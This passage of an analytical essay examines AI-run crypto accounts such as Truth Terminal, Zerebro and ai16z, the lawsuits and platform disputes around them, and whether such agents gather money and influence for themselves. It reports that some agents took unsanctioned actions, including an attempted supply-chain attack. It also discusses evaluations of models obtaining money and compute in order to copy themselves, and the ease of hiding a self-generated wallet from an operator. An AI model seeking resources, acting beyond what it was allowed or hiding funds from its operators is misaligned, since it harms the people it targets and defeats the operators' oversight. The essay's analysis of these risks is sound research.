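Two groups of investors have brought cases close to this problem, although both complain more about what the founders claimed than about what a model posted. In the more detailed suit, *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), Beckwith alleges that Zerebro's founders bought about 15% of the token's supply in the same transaction that created it, on 25 October 2024, and soon held 17%. No independent buyer held more than about 2%. His lawyers claim to have traced over $12 million from the founders' wallets to exchanges and estimate that the founders took out about $50 million in all.

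Beckwith describes the founders' tokens as effectively free, and the arithmetic supports him. He gives the first purchase as 153,285,714.29 tokens. Ignoring fees, a first buyer on pump.fun's bonding curve would get exactly that many for 5 SOL, or about $735 at mid-October prices.

He also holds both founders responsible for statements on Zerebro's official channels when readers couldn't tell who was speaking. He alleges that the agent didn't control its own wallets or social media accounts and couldn't function without the founders' direct intervention. If he is right, the founders answer for the posts. They could respond that the agent did act alone. That would help against the charge that they lied about the technology, but they would then have to explain why they let an unsupervised program promote a token they owned a sixth of.

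The suit over ai16z has ended. ClaimDepot identifies the plaintiff as Gorka Pikabea, who lives in Spain, and the defendants as Walters, Eliza Labs, Sebastian Quinn-Watson, the fund and up to 50 unnamed others. Pikabea sued only parties that a court could order to pay, which left out the "founding AI" that was supposed to run the fund.

In August 2026 Walters announced that the project had settled by handing over its remaining treasury and available funds, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). He called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project couldn't afford to fight it. The treasury held only $138,957 the previous November, so unless the other funds were large, the investors got back very little of what they lost. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether it was deceptive to present the fund as AI-run.

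Walters declared the token dead and said the foundation behind it was winding down. He wrote that he would start again without a token "since I own the IP", meaning the project's intellectual property. Token buyers had no claim to the software or the name.

Both sets of investors sued under laws against deceptive selling and similar wrongs, and none of the six claims in *Beckwith v. Yu* is under securities law. Neither case would settle what happens when an operator truthfully says a model wrote the posts but does not disclose owning the coin praised in them.

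### Labels

X's developer policy has long required people who run bots through X's programming interface to disclose that the account is a bot and who is responsible for it. X also offers a label that links a bot's account to its operator's account. The label shows readers who can change or stop the bot, but not whether that person chooses the posts.

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide AI systems meant to deal directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties.

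The exception for reviewed text could favour curated accounts. If aixbt's market commentary counts as informing the public, its operators would have to label posts that go out automatically. They might not have to label posts that an editor had approved, provided they accepted responsibility for the content. Truth Terminal's jokes about goatse would probably fall outside the labelling duty.

### Losing the audience

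An operator who follows the labeling rules can still lose the account. X decides who may post on its site, and an operator can't move followers to another platform the way they can move tokens to another wallet. In June 2025, for example, X suspended Eliza Labs's account and Walters's.

The company gave its version of events in a lawsuit it filed that August. According to CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization*, Eliza Labs was already paying X over $20,000 a year in fees. After meetings at X's headquarters in February, X allegedly demanded that it buy a licence for $600,000 a year, about 30 times as much. After the suspension, X allegedly asked for extensive technical documents before it would restore the accounts. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* reports that the company also claims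 X used technical information from Eliza Labs to launch copycat AI products.

Eliza Labs argued that X had broken American competition law by using its power over short public posts to suppress a rival. MLex's *Software developer hits X Corp. with US antitrust claims over de-platforming* (2025) reports that X allegedly suspended the accounts to pressure Eliza Labs into buying the licence. The purpose mattered because a law called Section 230 generally protects platforms from lawsuits over moderation decisions. According to Law Commentary, Eliza Labs said the law didn't apply because the suspensions were business decisions. It asked the court to restore the accounts and to stop X from blocking links to its website and its published code.

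Its lawyers also argued that X's nearest competitors, Bluesky and Threads, had too few users to compete at scale. They needed an argument like this to show that X was a monopoly, but it has some support, since most of the accounts that promoted coins built their audiences on X. Zerebro had already lost its X account by then.

No court decided whether X had acted lawfully. MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* reports that the two sides agreed to drop all the claims. MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025) reports that a federal court in Texas dismissed the antitrust claims in December 2025 at Eliza Labs' request. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the company can't bring them again. Walters was posting on X again by August 2026, when he told holders there that their token was dead.

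## Do these cases show AI agents gathering influence and money for themselves?

In October 2024, people on X shared Truth Terminal's story as an early example of something some AI safety researchers had predicted. The posts described a language model with strong goals that had charmed people into acting for it. One man built tools for it and gave it an audience, another sent it $50,000, and strangers sent tokens to its wallet.

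The argument for this prediction is that money and influence help with almost any goal, from curing a disease to spreading an obscene meme. A capable AI system with goals of its own would therefore tend to seek both, even if nobody had asked it to. Persuading people is an obvious way to start, since a program can't act physically. If Truth Terminal gained money and influence with a free model and obscene jokes, more capable systems could presumably do so on a larger scale.

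Text from a language model can clearly set off events that make some people rich. The claim that AI agents gather money for themselves is stronger, because it also requires that the model sought the money and ended up with it.

### Is it just a story about crypto?

Sceptics replied at the time that the episode had much more to do with crypto than with AI. GOAT's market capitalisation wasn't money, a stranger had made the coin, and the bot's tokens were gifts from people who found it funny or wanted publicity. Memecoin traders will bid up almost any joke, so GOAT's rise is much better evidence about those traders than about the model.

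The facts in this reply are right, but traders bought GOAT partly because they believed an AI had picked it, as the sell-off over "grouops" showed.

The crypto setting helps explain why the episode was so easy, but it doesn't make the episode irrelevant to the argument about AI, as the sceptics' reply overlooks. Banks check a customer's identity before opening an account, but a program can create a crypto wallet for itself, as TEE_HEE did. If software ever holds money that no person controls, it will probably hold crypto first.

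### A story that people acted on

In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and the ethnographer Beth Singler call the episode a vivid illustration of "hyperstition". The word combines "hype" and "superstition" and means a story that helps to make itself true. Nick Land, a philosopher associated with the idea, described it in 2015 as "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component". For example, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can ruin a sound bank if enough depositors believe it.

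GOAT's creation and rise in price can be explained without assuming that the model wanted anything. The model wrote that it would keep posting about Goatseus Maximus until it existed, and a stranger then created the coin. Traders repeated the story of an AI with its own coin, which raised the price, and the higher price made the story more impressive.

Andreessen believed that Land's writing was in Truth Terminal's training text. If he was right, the model was trained on a theory of self-fulfilling stories before it wrote that it would "manifest" one, so the statement looks more like imitation than a plan.

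The weakness of this reading is that people notice hyperstitions only when they come true. Truth Terminal also wrote that it would get Ayrey elected prime minister of New Zealand, which has not happened. A theory that explains the coin should also explain why that story did not come true. The difference is probably that GOAT cost its creator almost nothing and might bring a profit, while making Ayrey prime minister would have taken a great deal of work by people with no reason to do it.

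Shanahan and Singler also describe a slower loop through training data. The stories about AI in a model's training text determine which AI characters it can play, so stories that people post today may shape later models. Ayrey told Agnew that he hoped to use this loop deliberately by publishing enough "aspirational" text to make future models better behaved. But later models could also learn from the story of the bot that asked a billionaire for money and got rich. It is unknown whether that story has made any later model more likely to ask for money.

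### Four questions

The strong claim combines several ideas that can be true or false separately. It helps to ask four questions about each account:

- Did the model pursue money consistently?
- Did its own choices cause the gain?
- Could it spend the money without a person?
- Could it keep the money against its operator's wishes?

Truth Terminal asked Andreessen for money, but its posts from the same few days were inconsistent about whether it wanted a token.

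Shanahan and Singler explain that a language model performs a single pass of calculation for each word or piece of a word it produces, and is inactive the rest of the time. Unlike a person, it can't go on wanting money between conversations, so any lasting interest in money had to be stored in the model's training or in the old text that the program put back into its prompt. An interest stored this way could still be the model's own, just as a company's strategy can be kept in a document. But Ayrey chose the training text and selected the posts, and traders kept mentioning coins, so the interest could have come from them.

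The agents that steadily pursued money did so mostly because people had set them up to. Sage told the AI Village's agents to raise funds, and iLands' agents go dormant if they run out of tokens. Researchers have written such goals into tests for years. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) includes an example in which one copy of a model asks another to find ways to make money, with the ultimate goal "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". Another copy reports that they have about $2,000 of credit with OpenAI and $300 with a hosting company.

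Lobstar Wilde is a useful contrast. Its operator told it only to have fun, and it gave tokens away.

Truth Terminal's posts caused its gain, in that nobody would have made a coin called Goatseus Maximus if it hadn't written about one. But posts can make money without being written for that purpose. To show that Truth Terminal was pursuing money, one would need evidence that it posted about goatse because that paid, and would have switched to another subject that paid better.

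The timing suggests that Truth Terminal wasn't posting about goatse to make money, because it was already doing so three months before the GOAT coin existed. It promoted GOAT only after traders and Ayrey had shown it the coin. Ayrey also told Agnew that Truth Terminal "reasons like a toddler", which would make it unlikely to have planned a financial scheme three months ahead.

The clearest examples of an agent earning money through its own actions involve tiny sums, such as the $70 that Pip got after asking for work.

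Truth Terminal couldn't spend money on its own, because Ayrey managed the wallet. Several other accounts could, but a thief took aixbt's money and Lobstar Wilde gave its tokens away by mistake. The ability to spend isn't a sign of skill, since an operator only has to connect the model to a wallet.

Ayrey could have emptied Truth Terminal's wallet whenever he liked. TEE_HEE and the Spore.fun agents, whose wallet keys were stored in protected hardware, came closest to independence. The Spore.fun developers could stop an agent with their kill switch, but that wouldn't necessarily have given them its money. But people designed this setup and chose to give up their own access, so the models didn't take the money away from anyone.

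| Account | Pursued money consistently? | Own choices caused the gain? | Could spend it alone? | Could keep it from the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Unclear; it contradicted itself | Partly | No | No |
| aixbt | Unclear | Unclear; its advice is untested | Yes | No |
| Lobstar Wilde | No; it gave money away | Partly; strangers made its coin | Yes | No |
| Spore.fun's first agent | Yes, because the rules required it | Partly; developers helped with the launches | Yes | Partly |
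| Neuro-sama | No sign of it | Partly; Vedal built and ran the show | No | No |
| Pip | Yes, under iLands' rules | Largely, for $70 | Its computing budget, yes | No |

A defender of the strong claim could object that spending and keeping money are the wrong tests. If an AI system can charm people, a loyal human can hold the wallet key for it. On this view, the most valuable thing Truth Terminal gained was Ayrey himself, who built its tools, looked after its money and planned a legal body to hold it.

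This objection has some merit, but Ayrey's help is weak evidence of loyalty because he owned GOAT himself and gained when the bot did well. Conflicts between the model's output and his wishes are a better test. When the model kept writing about crypto and he wanted less of it, he built a filter and easily got his way. A more persuasive model might have talked him out of the filter, which would have been much stronger evidence for the claim than anything that happened with GOAT.

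### Ten thousand accounts

Famous accounts are also a biased sample, because hardly anyone hears about the ones that fail. Suppose that 10,000 people each start an AI-run account, and that each account has a 1 in 5,000 chance of going viral through luck alone. Any particular account will almost certainly fail. But the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

On average, two will succeed. Reporters will write about those two and ask what was special about their models, even though nothing was.

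The account's getting rich therefore doesn't show that the model was good at getting rich. Truth Terminal may still have been more than lucky, because some accounts may really be better than others. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 are gifted and each has a 1 in 10 chance of going viral. On average, one of them will go viral, alongside the two lucky accounts. If all we know about an account is that it went viral, the chance that it is gifted is about one in three, up from one in a thousand before we knew it had gone viral.

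A second success would be much more informative. A gifted account has a 1 in 10 chance of repeating its success, while a lucky one has a 1 in 5,000 chance. But the second success has to be independent of the first, which is rare for famous accounts because fame makes everything they do afterwards more likely to spread. Fartcoin, the other big coin in Truth Terminal's wallet, doesn't count as a repeat either, because it came from two copies of Claude.

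The number of attempts is unknown. The thousands of agents launched on Virtuals are the right comparison for aixbt, but Truth Terminal came before most of them and inspired many. It should instead be compared with the odd AI projects that hobbyists put online up to mid-2024, which nobody seems to have counted.

Luck also matters less to the broader worry about AI, because a person or AI system that could run all 10,000 accounts wouldn't need to know in advance which would succeed. It would collect money from about two of them and abandon the rest. The calculation therefore weakens the case that any single model is talented, but it also shows that a large group of models could bring in money without talent.

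### What would a stronger model change?

Truth Terminal ran on an openly available model from 2024. A better model in the same setup still wouldn't have had the wallet key, but it might have been better at asking for it. There is now good evidence that recent models can persuade people to hand over money, at least in small amounts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraisers from a British firm, AppcoUK. The firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, so the researchers chose that charity to give the fundraisers the best chance. They recruited 2,888 people online and randomly assigned each one to a text chat with the AI, with a fundraiser, or with a chatbot that stuck to a neutral topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their chat partner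 was human. The persuasive chats typically lasted ten minutes. Each participant could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

Compared with people who had the neutral chat, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6p more. The AI was more than three times as effective because more people gave and those who did gave larger amounts.

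The gap between the AI and the fundraisers is more certain than the ratio. The gap's 95% confidence interval runs from 11.3p to 18.1p. The ratio is less certain because both effects depend on the same neutral group of only 341 people, and if that group was unusually generous or stingy, both effects would shift together. The interval for the fundraisers' effect runs from 1.5p to 11.6p. With the gap held at 14.7p, the AI could be from a little over twice to about eleven times as effective.

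The stakes were also very low. AppcoUK's real donors had given about £36.50 each, while the participants were deciding what to do with a pound they had just received. A fundraiser holding six chats an hour would have raised about 40p extra an hour, and the researchers were paying each fundraiser £140 an hour. People may be much more reluctant to give away £36 of their own money than a £1 windfall. Fundraisers may also do better by voice or face to face, where they don't have to type.

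It is unclear why the AI did so well at raising money. Participants rated it above the fundraisers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, but people who feel convinced may give high marks for everything.

The same researchers have a better explanation for the AI's success in changing political opinions, which they tested separately from donations. In those chats, the AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and had it write at human length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. If speed and volume also explain the donations, the AI's advantage may not carry over to an account like Truth Terminal, which posts short jokes to everyone at once.

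None of the money went to Claude, and Claude didn't choose to raise it. The researchers picked the charity, wrote the instructions and paid the audience to be there. The experiment supports one part of the strong claim, that a model's words can get people to give money, but it isn't evidence for or against the other parts.

### Getting money without an audience

An AI system could seek resources directly, without first gaining followers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models on the skills they would need to copy themselves onto other computers, which include obtaining money and computing power. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and renting computers from a cloud provider.

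According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at getting money and computing power, but worse at setting up a copy of themselves and keeping it running.

AISI warns that the tests are simplified and that the models would probably fail in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of completing each step of a four-step plan would complete all four only about 13% of the time, even if nobody were trying to detect it.

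These results are over a year old, and models have improved a lot since then, so the current success rate could be considerably higher. As of October 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer results from these tests.

The accounts on X also fit this pattern. Several could receive and spend money, but none could reliably keep operating if its operator wanted to stop it. A program can generate a wallet key by itself, so hiding money from an operator may be easier than running long enough to spend it.

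There is evidence from other settings that recent models sometimes act against people's wishes. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A later post examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the targets rely on. Neither description mentions money, but such incidents make it harder to assume that an agent will do only what its operator had in mind. That assumption is still reasonable for most of the accounts in the table.

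### Persuading people once and keeping them

Winning a donation in ten minutes is a different skill from holding an audience for months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the donation experiment's participants again, about four and a half months after their chats, and gave them another £1. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much people donated this time. The AI's effect on political opinions lasted longer, but it had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, typically after ten months.

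One chat is admittedly a hard test of lasting influence. An account can reach its followers every day, while nobody in the experiment had a second conversation about the charity. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest studying whether repeated chats would sustain the effect or strengthen it. But an account first has to make people want to come back, and the experiment can't measure that because participants were paid to take part.

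Audience size can also matter more than persuasive skill. At the experiment's rates, a fundraiser who reached 10,000 people would raise £660, and an AI that reached 3,000 would raise slightly less, £639. Truth Terminal's following grew about 6,000-fold between the summer of 2024 and 2025, mostly because of Andreessen and a coin someone else made. Making each post three times as persuasive would have had little effect by comparison.

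Getting people to reply is also a problem. ColonistOne got replies to just under 3% of its emails. If every reply led to a chat that made as much money as those in the experiment, 100 emails would bring in about 64p.

Stronger models haven't yet shown that they can solve this problem alone. The AI Village's newer agents did worse than its older ones, though under harder conditions, and Neuro-sama still depends on its developer and moderators. A better test would give a current model a new account with no famous patron, no coin and no human choosing its posts, then count how many people still read it after six months. The test would need hundreds of such accounts, for the reason shown by the 10,000 invented ones.
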